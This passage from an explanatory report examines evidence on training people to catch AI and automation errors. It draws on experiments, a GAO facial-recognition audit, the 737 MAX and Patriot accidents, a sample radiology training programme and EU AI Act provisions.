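Knowing more about AI could also make people too confident in what they produce with it. In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic questions from the LSAT with ChatGPT. On average, participants answered 13 correctly but thought they had answered 16.5. They did better than people in an earlier study who worked without AI (9.5), but slightly worse than ChatGPT alone (13.7).

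Participants also rated their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding overestimated their score more, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.21, or about 4% of the variation). Self-rated critical appraisal and practical use of AI did not correlate significantly with overestimation. The result therefore applies only to technical understanding, while a course on AI errors would mainly try to teach critical appraisal.

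Self-ratings may also account for some of the correlation. People who generally think highly of themselves will tend to overrate both their technical knowledge and their test performance, even if neither affects the other.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, averaging 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. None of the three scales on which they rated their own AI literacy correlated significantly with the number of correct answers, or with how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong. This result resembles the consultant experiment, in which an overview of prompting did not visibly help people on a case that GPT-4 handled badly.

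Fernandes and colleagues found the same overall pattern in a second study of 452 people, who could earn money by judging their own performance accurately.

### Why these comparisons cannot isolate training

People who know a lot about AI differ from others in ways that also affect their decisions. Suppose a hospital offers 200 nurses a voluntary course on AI errors. The 100 who sign up already accept 40% of wrong AI advice, while the other 100 accept 60%. Even if the course has no effect, a survey afterwards will show that the trained nurses accept wrong advice 20 percentage points less often than the untrained ones.

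The bias can also go the other way. If managers send the nurses who have made the most mistakes for training, a useful course may appear to make people worse. Researchers can adjust for age or experience, but not for a difference they didn't measure, such as how carefully people work.

If the hospital trained the nurses in random order and tested everyone halfway through, it would avoid the problem and still train them all.

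### What workers report about checking and training

In a 2026 survey of 2,000 UK workers, 24% said they verify AI answers, 16% said they receive AI training related to their role, and 35% said they had received no AI training. O'Reilly, which commissioned the survey, sells training and so benefits if employers believe their staff need more of it.

A larger academic survey, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. About two thirds of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output at work without evaluating it, and about two in five of all respondents reported any AI training. The university researchers worked in partnership with KPMG, a consultancy that sells AI services.

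Neither survey shows that training leads people to check more. In the UK survey, 24% verify answers and 16% receive role-related training. If both percentages refer to the same group of workers, at least a third of those who verify answers receive no such training. They may have learned to check on the job or in a general course, or may simply be careful.

Surveys also provide little evidence about whether workers check AI output enough. Skipping the check may be reasonable when AI suggests a slide title, but not when it calculates a drug dose. People may also describe a quick glance as verification, and even thorough checks sometimes failed in the Berlin experiments.

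### Facial recognition in US federal agencies

Records of who took a course are more reliable than people's own reports. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined such records in *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), an audit of seven law enforcement agencies that used commercial or nonprofit services to identify suspects and victims. An investigator uploads a photo, and the software uses machine learning to search a gallery of up to billions of images for possible matches. A match is only a lead, and the main danger of over-reliance is that an investigator treats it as an identification.

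Four of the agencies were still using such services in April 2023.

| Agency | Training in facial recognition | Length | Required by April 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) | A course on policy, limitations and privacy, and another on the service Clearview AI | 3.5 hours and 1 hour | Yes, since 2021 |
| Marshals Service | Clearview AI's own course, with a yearly refresher | About 4 hours | Yes, since February 2023 |
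| FBI | A course on comparing faces and interpreting results | 24 hours | No, only recommended to some staff |
| Customs and Border Protection | No specific course required | – | No |

Between October 2019 and March 2022, the agencies with available data ran about 63,000 facial recognition searches, about 60,000 of them before the agencies required any training in the technology. At the FBI, only ten of the 196 staff who had used a facial recognition service had completed such training.

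Requiring training did not ensure that everyone took it. In the first year or so after HSI introduced a training requirement, 15 of its 106 Clearview AI users ran searches without first completing the course. Those 15 users ran 21% of all searches, an average of about 38 each, compared with 23 for trained users. HSI officials told GAO that they were unaware of any untrained users.

GAO recommended that the FBI require training and that HSI's parent agency monitor who completes it. The audit is good evidence that agencies let people use the software without training. It provides no evidence that the courses prevent errors, because the auditors examined whether staff were trained but not how often they misidentified someone. The auditors also did not evaluate the content of the courses, because no national training standard exists.

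Weak control over access was a separate problem. Headquarters officials at three agencies learned only afterward that staff had been using free trial accounts, so a better course would not have reached these users. The Marshals Service cut its active accounts from 103 to three and had those three trained people run searches for everyone else. They get more practice than an occasional user would, and the agency can review their work more easily.

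According to GAO, the FBI adopted a training requirement in December 2023, and HSI introduced a yearly check of its users in June 2024. Because the requirements began at different times, researchers could compare the accuracy of leads before and after each one. HSI already tells its staff to log the results of every search, but someone would also have to determine which leads were correct.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

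The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes involved conventional automation, which follows fixed rules instead of learning from data. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate again after the pilots countered it.

Pilots of the previous 737 model moved to the MAX after a short computer-based course, with no session in a flight simulator. Boeing did not explain MCAS in the course or the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610. The pilots faced a vibrating control column, conflicting speed and altitude readings, and a nose that kept dropping, and they could not have known that MCAS was pushing the nose down. In March 2019, a similar failure brought down Ethiopian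 Airlines Flight 302. The two crashes killed 346 people.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in a 2019 safety recommendation report that Boeing had expected pilots to recognise an unwanted MCAS activation and respond with existing procedures. Boeing had tested this in a simulator, but without the faulty sensor and the many alarms it set off, so the tests did not show whether pilots could catch the system's error under realistic conditions.

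Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed nine contributing factors in its 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash. One was the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training. Others included MCAS's dependence on a single sensor, a badly calibrated replacement sensor, and incomplete records of a fault on the previous flight. In 2020, a US House of Representatives committee found that Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed that training.

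The Lion Air pilots fought against MCAS without knowing what it was, so the crash is not a case of automation bias (trusting an automated system too much). A general warning about automation would have given them little to act on. They needed to know that the function existed and how to stop it.

The Ethiopian crash suggests that written information may not be enough. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told airlines which procedure to use if the aircraft pushed its nose down without a command. The Ethiopian pilots switched off the electric motor that MCAS controlled, as the procedure required, but they were flying so fast that they could not turn the backup wheel by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

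Ethiopian investigators blamed the crash on MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automated flight-control software. The American safety board agreed that MCAS was central but objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to how the crew managed speed and controls. Simulator practice might have helped the crew with both, but a system that needed two sensors to agree might never have put them in that position. Before the MAX returned to service, the regulator required both a redesign of MCAS and simulator training. Because the two changes were made together, we can't tell from later safety records how much the training contributed.

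### Patriot missiles in 2003

In the Iraq War, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March 2003 and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three people. The Patriot system was also conventional automation. Its software classified objects on radar by fixed criteria such as speed and flight path, and the crew could approve or stop an attack.

The UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, describes the first case. The software misclassified the descending Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. According to the summary, they were fully trained but had been taught to react quickly and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats rather than the specific ones in Iraq, and had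 not focused on recognising false alarms.

This training may have increased the danger. The crews learned to act on the software's classification, which makes sense when many missiles are approaching and a few seconds' delay could be fatal. But in Iraq, friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 friendly flights and nine missile engagements. Even a low rate of false alarms would have put many more friendly aircraft at risk than there were missiles to stop.

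British investigators also found problems that better training could not have fixed. The criteria for identifying a missile were too broad, and the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly was not working. The battery lacked communications that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, the displays and the training to support it.

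Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents to a combination of human and machine failures, made worse by an organisational habit of defaulting to automatic settings. The most important detail for an employer may be the order to trust the system. Telling staff to question AI advice will have little effect if their supervisors expect them to accept it within seconds.

### Accidents and the errors that people catch

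These cases include problems that experiments usually exclude. Researchers make sure that everyone in the trained group takes the course, but some HSI staff started without it. Researchers also know what the system does and can explain it, whereas Boeing did not explain an important function. The consequences are also more serious outside experiments, and Wang and Baiocchi note that the person who receives an algorithm's advice is often not the person whose outcome matters. Passengers and patients bear the results of decisions that, in an experiment, may lower only a participant's score.

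However, investigators seldom examine cases in which someone catches the error. The Lion Air aircraft had suffered the same sensor failure on its previous flight. That crew, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, switched off the electric motor and landed safely at their destination. They had received no training on MCAS either. If the next flight had also landed safely, the incident might have remained a maintenance problem with an incomplete report.

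Looking only at accidents can make useful training seem ineffective. Suppose 900 of 1,000 operators have taken a course that halves their risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1% a year. On average, the trained operators will have nine accidents a year and the 100 untrained operators two, so about 82% of the accidents will involve trained people.

Accidents can also make training look more important than it is. If every operator of a system has had poor training, investigators will find poor training in every accident, but they would also find it in every shift that ended safely. Pilots flew the MAX on many thousands of uneventful flights without knowing about MCAS. The crash reports show that the missing information could contribute to a disaster, but not how much the risk would have fallen if Boeing had provided it.

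Employers could fill part of this gap by recording cases in which staff overrule an AI and later finding out who was right. They would also need to review a random sample of accepted advice, because staff don't overrule errors they fail to notice. They could then estimate how often trained and untrained staff accept wrong advice and reject correct advice.

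## What training for safe operation would have to contain

Each of the experiments and accidents described so far is relevant to part of what a course might teach, but none tests a full programme for people who work with AI in high-stakes jobs. The table lists seven components such a programme would need. "Tested" means researchers compared the decisions of people with and without the component. "Inferred" means related results suggest the component, and "proposed" means it rests on argument or on practice in other fields.

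| Component | Status | Main reason to include it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at the job without AI | Inferred | Chiang and Yin's course reduced over-reliance only among people who were good at the task |
| Knowledge of where this system fails | Tested on laypeople, inferred for professionals | A short text naming the AI's weak spot reduced over-reliance |
| Practice on planted errors, with feedback | Tested, with mixed results | It helped skilled students in Berlin, but brief versions online did not help |
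| A checking routine that fits the time available | Inferred | People drop checks that cost too much, and can look at a reading without taking it in |
| Rehearsal of overriding the system and escalating | Proposed | Patriot crews had learned to trust the system and act fast |
| Refreshers | Proposed | Skills and caution may fade with use |
| A pass mark based on decisions | Proposed | Questionnaires say little about whether people catch errors |

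### Why better automation can need more training

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that operators of industrial plants need more training once machines do most of the work. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than routine work because something has already gone wrong, but the operator has had little practice because the machine does the routine work. Operators of more reliable machines get even less practice, so Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

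Bainbridge also doubted the value of classroom teaching. People remember what they use often, and the knowledge needed to run a plant develops only through use and feedback. Operators who are taught the theory without practical exercises will probably not understand much of it or remember it for long. She proposed letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impossible. A breast-screening clinic could do the same by switching the software off for some cases every week.

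Bainbridge supported her argument with studies of skill and attention, but did not compare training programmes. Her argument also fits some jobs better than others. Plant operators may do nothing by hand for months, while radiologists with a detection tool still look at every image, so their skills may decline more slowly. New radiologists may be the greater worry. Bainbridge noted that the first automated plants relied on people who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

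Training can also add to the problem it is meant to solve. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea to the profession that designs work around people, including its reliance on training and procedures. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

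### Skill and reliance in a lung-cancer experiment

*Predictive AI Can Support Human Learning while Preserving Error Diversity* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether training should include the AI. It recruited 336 medical students with no experience of radiology at a Chinese teaching hospital. After a one-hour lecture, the students attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. For half the students, the instructor's material included an AI's output, which outlined each suspicious spot, measured it and gave the probability of cancer. All the students then judged 30 chest scans, and half of each group had the AI's help. The AI was right on 25 of the 30.

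| AI in the workshop | AI in the test | Accuracy | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 68% | – | – |
| Yes | No | 71% | – | – |
| No | Yes | 75% | 77% | 33% |
| Yes | Yes | 81% | 84% | 35% |

Learning with the AI in the workshop led students to accept more of its right advice (less under-reliance) but had no clear effect on how often they accepted its wrong advice (over-reliance). Their d′, which measures how well they told right advice from wrong, rose from about 1.2 to 1.4, entirely because they accepted more right advice. This was a good result here because the students were less accurate than the AI and had more to gain from accepting good advice. Even the best group scored slightly below the AI's 83%.

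The workshop taught students to diagnose cancer while viewing the AI's output. It was not designed to teach them to catch the AI's errors, so the experiment is not evidence against practice at catching them. The AI's advice was wrong in only five cases, so the last column depends heavily on those five scans. The analysis also treats every decision as independent even though each student made several, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are.

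Students who had the AI only in the test found nine percentage points fewer of the cancers than students who never had it. They were still more accurate overall because they raised far fewer false alarms, so measuring accuracy alone would have hidden the missed cancers. Students who had the AI in both phases found about five percentage points more of the cancers than those who never had it, though chance could explain that gain.

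The AI also seems to have taught students something about the job. Among students tested without AI, those from the AI workshop were three points more accurate than the rest (95% confidence interval 0 to 6). In a second experiment with 240 other students, He, Li and colleagues gave one group the AI for the first 15 test cases and then removed it. On the last 15 cases, this group was right 88% of the time, compared with 78% for students who had never had the AI. This counts against the fear that using AI immediately weakens beginners' skills, but it does not address the slow loss of experts' existing skills that Bainbridge described.

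### Errors, checks and overrides

A clinic can use its own records to teach staff how the system fails. Staff run the software on old cases with proven outcomes and sort its errors by type of image, tumour and patient. A radiologist then learns, for example, that the tool misses cancers mostly in dense tissue. The training has to include missed cancers as well as false markers, because practice on one kind of failure protected the Berlin students only against that kind.

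Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Her warning applies most directly to errors planted in daily work, but errors planted in practice sessions could also leave trainees distrusting the tool. Trainers could reduce this risk by stating the tool's true error rate and ending the session with a long run of cases at that rate, though there is no evidence yet that either measure works.

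A checking routine must also fit the working day. In the earlier invented example, a routine that adds 20 seconds to every case would take 44 hours over 8,000 cases. Restricting it to the 40% of images that show dense tissue would take 18 hours and still cover 93% of the software's errors. The routine should end with the radiologist noting what she saw in each area, because some students in Berlin opened every necessary reading but could not report it correctly. Taking notes does not guarantee attention, however, since Bainbridge observed that people who keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

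Overriding the AI is partly a social skill. A radiologist who disagrees with an all-clear has to recall the patient, give a reason and perhaps defend the decision to a colleague. In training, she would rehearse all of this on a practice case, then report the error to whoever monitors the software. Trainees should also learn when to stop using the tool, for example after several similar misses in a week. Supervisors need to take part because they decide whether staff have the time and permission to disagree. Practice at disagreeing does not ensure that people disagree at the right moments. In child welfare, such practice brought novices closer to experienced workers, but this does not show that either group was right.

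### Simulator training for airline pilots

Airline pilots already train much like this. US rules generally require captains to have simulator training or a formal check every six months and other airline pilots every 12, though regulators can approve different schedules. European rules require a check about every six months. In a typical session, an instructor triggers failures such as an engine fire, the crew deals with them, and everyone discusses the result before repeating the exercise. Since 2019, US airlines have also had to train pilots to fly manually in difficult conditions and to cope with unreliable airspeed readings.

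This is expensive. A full-flight simulator, which moves and gives a realistic view from the cockpit, typically costs more than $10 million. Suppose an hour in one costs $500 and an instructor another $100. A four-hour session for a crew of two then costs $2,400, or $1,200 per pilot. Training each pilot every six months would cost $2,400 a year per pilot, before counting wages and lost flying days. Boeing promised Southwest $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training, which also suggests how much airlines will pay to avoid it.

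A clinic could copy some of this cheaply, because a radiologist's simulator needs only an ordinary workstation and old images. Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of an industrial plant, and a realistic one was needed only to teach fast, accurate reactions.

Aviation also differs from work with AI tools in other ways. An engine fire sets off an alarm, but an image with a cancer that the software missed looks like any other. Pilots in a simulator expect something to fail, so performing well there does not show that they would notice a silent error during routine work. Aircraft systems also change less often than many AI tools, and engineers can usually list how those systems fail. Even that list can be incomplete, as the omission of MCAS from the 737 MAX course showed. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody knows about, so Bainbridge wanted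 training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

### How many errors a test needs

A pass mark based on decisions requires more cases than most courses include. To estimate one person's acceptance rate for wrong advice, b, within a margin m with 95% confidence, a trainer needs about

n = 1.96² × b × (1 − b) ÷ m²

wrong recommendations. For a margin of ten percentage points (m = 0.1), this gives:

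| True acceptance rate | Wrong recommendations needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 35 |
| 20% | 62 |
| 30% | 81 |
| 50% | 97 |

Nobody knows in advance what share of the software's errors a person will catch, so the safe choice is to test each person on 97 errors. If the software were wrong in 2% of cases, a radiologist would have to read 4,850 cases to see that many. If the trainer makes a quarter of the advice wrong, 388 cases are enough. With five errors, as in the lung-cancer experiment, the margin of error for one person's score is about 44 percentage points either way, which is too wide to decide who may work with the tool.

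The formula covers one kind of error, so a test needs 97 false all-clears and 97 false markers to estimate how often a radiologist accepts each, to within ten percentage points.

### A sample programme for breast screening

The following programme is for radiologists who read mammograms with a detection tool. The numbers are illustrative and nobody has tested them together.

| Stage | Cases | Wrong AI advice | Feedback | Time |
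|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading without AI | 60 | – | After each case | 2 hours |
| Briefing on the tool's errors, rehearsal of overriding | A few examples | All | Discussion | 1 hour |
| Practice with the tool | 120 | 30 unmarked cancers, 10 false markers | After each case | 4 hours |
| Test | 520 | 97 unmarked cancers, 33 false markers | After the whole test | 6 hours |
| Refresher every six months | 80 | 15 unmarked cancers, 5 false markers | After each case | 3 hours |

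During practice, the radiologist records her own answer before the tool's markers appear. During the test, which takes six one-hour sessions, she uses the tool as she will at work. Most of the planted errors are cancers the tool leaves unmarked, because Taib and colleagues found that these did more harm than false markers. The test includes 33 false markers, which gives a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, small enough to identify someone who accepts nearly all of them.

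The pass mark has to reflect what a good reader can do. In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, the typical reader working alone missed 29% of the cancers that the software left unmarked, and 61% when using the software. Suppose a clinic passes anyone who misses at most 38 of the 97 unmarked cancers. A radiologist whose true miss rate is 29% has a 99% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 50% has a 2% chance. Someone with a true rate of 40% passes about half the time, so people who score near the pass mark should get more practice and a second test with new cases.

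The clinic also needs to limit how often a radiologist can reject correct advice. Otherwise, a radiologist could pass by treating every unmarked image as suspicious. The clinic might allow 39 errors on the 390 cases where the tool is right (10%), and adjust that limit to how its radiologists normally perform on such cases.

The programme takes about 13 hours before the refreshers. It would fit inside a 20-hour AI literacy course and differs from one mainly in what people do with the time. Each refresher tests a person on only 20 cases of wrong AI advice, which gives a margin of error of 22 percentage points, too wide to grade an individual. Ten radiologists together make 200 such decisions, enough to show whether the department's overall performance has dropped sharply. The six-month interval comes from aviation, and a clinic could change it once it has its own results.

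Collecting enough cases may be harder than making time for the training. If the tool leaves ten cancers unmarked for every 10,000 women screened, as in the earlier example, getting the 127 unmarked cancers needed for practice and the test would require screening 127,000 women. A national screening programme could collect these cases and share them among clinics. A single clinic could instead remove the markers from cancers that the tool found, but these are probably easier to see than the ones it misses.

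Cancer is also far more common in the test than in the clinic, and radiologists who know this will search harder. Passing the test shows that a radiologist can find these cancers when she is alert. To learn whether she finds them on a normal day, the clinic would have to slip test cases into routine work and reveal each one before it could affect a patient's record. Airports already do this with security staff, using software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

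### When the software changes

Even an update that improves the software can make this training out of date. In the earlier example, the tool was wrong on 20% of images of dense tissue and 1% of the rest, or 8.6% overall. Suppose a new version is wrong on 4% of images of dense tissue and 6% of the rest.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on dense images, as a share of all images | 8.0% | 1.6% |
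| Errors on other images, as a share of all images | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| All errors | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Share of errors found on dense images | 93% | 31% |

The new version makes fewer errors, but more than two thirds of them are on images that aren't dense, where errors are six times as common as before. A radiologist who still gives her extra time to dense images and relaxes on the others, as she learned to do with the old version, might do worse than someone who never learned that pattern.

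*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rated how worried they were about patients in ten intensive-care cases. Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The nursing researchers who ran the experiment conclude that organisations have to test people and AI together, because neither experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from the AI's mistakes. They also warn that patching a system can introduce new weaknesses, which is a good reason to retest even experienced staff after an update.

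Retraining everyone after every small update would be wasteful. The clinic can first run the old and new versions on the same archived cases and list where the advice changed, which takes no radiologist's time. If the new version makes different errors, staff need a briefing and practice on those errors. The comparison is possible only if the vendor announces updates and lets customers test them before release.

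### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, has three provisions that bear on training. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. The Act's "high-risk" systems include those with uses listed in Annex III, such as certain biometric systems, and products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

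| Provision | Who must act | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Companies that supply AI and organisations that use it | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | 27 July 2026 in its new wording |
| Article 14 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | A system that people can oversee effectively | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Overseers with suitable competence, training, authority and support | The same dates as Article 14 |

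Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. The new version explicitly does not require them to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the amending regulation, the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and was a heavy burden on small ones. An employer can now meet Article 4 by giving staff a general course, without testing them.

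The European Commission's *Article 14* comes closer to the components listed above. It says that a high-risk system must enable overseers to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a modest goal, because Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

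Article 26, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, has the strongest wording on training. It requires the organisation to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". A regulator could reasonably read this as requiring proof that staff catch the system's errors. But none of the three articles mentions practice on errors, a pass mark or a retest, so an employer could also argue that an attendance certificate is enough.

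Software that detects cancer on mammograms would normally fall under the later date, because it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. Even then, the duties may not apply in every clinic, because a system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for products whose own safety laws give equal protection, and must settle the details by 2 August 2027. It cannot use this power to limit Article 26, so employers would still have to provide trained overseers.

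*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises how the law divides duties, arguing that its focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can warn of the bias in a manual, but it cannot control how many cases a hospital expects a radiologist to read in an hour.

### Changing the tool or the workflow

A redesigned tool affects every case and every user, including those who skipped the course, and its effect does not depend on what people remember from training. A common proposal is to make people think before they see the AI's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways to do this with 199 people, who had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away. People liked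 the most effective designs least. Those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

In a clinic, the software could hide its markers until the radiologist has recorded her own findings. If this added ten seconds to each case, it would add up to 22 hours over 8,000 cases, which is longer than the whole sample programme. She could also get into the habit of clicking through the first step to see the markers sooner.

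The AI tool could instead withhold some answers. Harvard's engineering school describes a later system by the same three researchers that chooses whether to give a recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer. It takes into account the user's skill, how much the user enjoys thinking problems through, and the AI's confidence. In two online experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. Those who used the version built for accuracy made better decisions than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation. The participants were not clinicians treating patients, and withholding an answer from a physician would raise liability questions that an online experiment does not.

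Redesign also has limits. Answering before seeing the AI's answer protects a radiologist only if she can read the image well enough to give a good answer herself. Accuracy cues may also depend on training, since the Lahore trial tested them only on physicians who had already taken a course.

Employers can easily combine the two approaches, because the first-answer step records what the radiologist thought before she saw the markers. When a biopsy or a later scan settles the case, the clinic can show her where she gave up a right answer or kept a wrong one. She then gets error practice during her ordinary work, on real mistakes made by the version of the tool she is using now.
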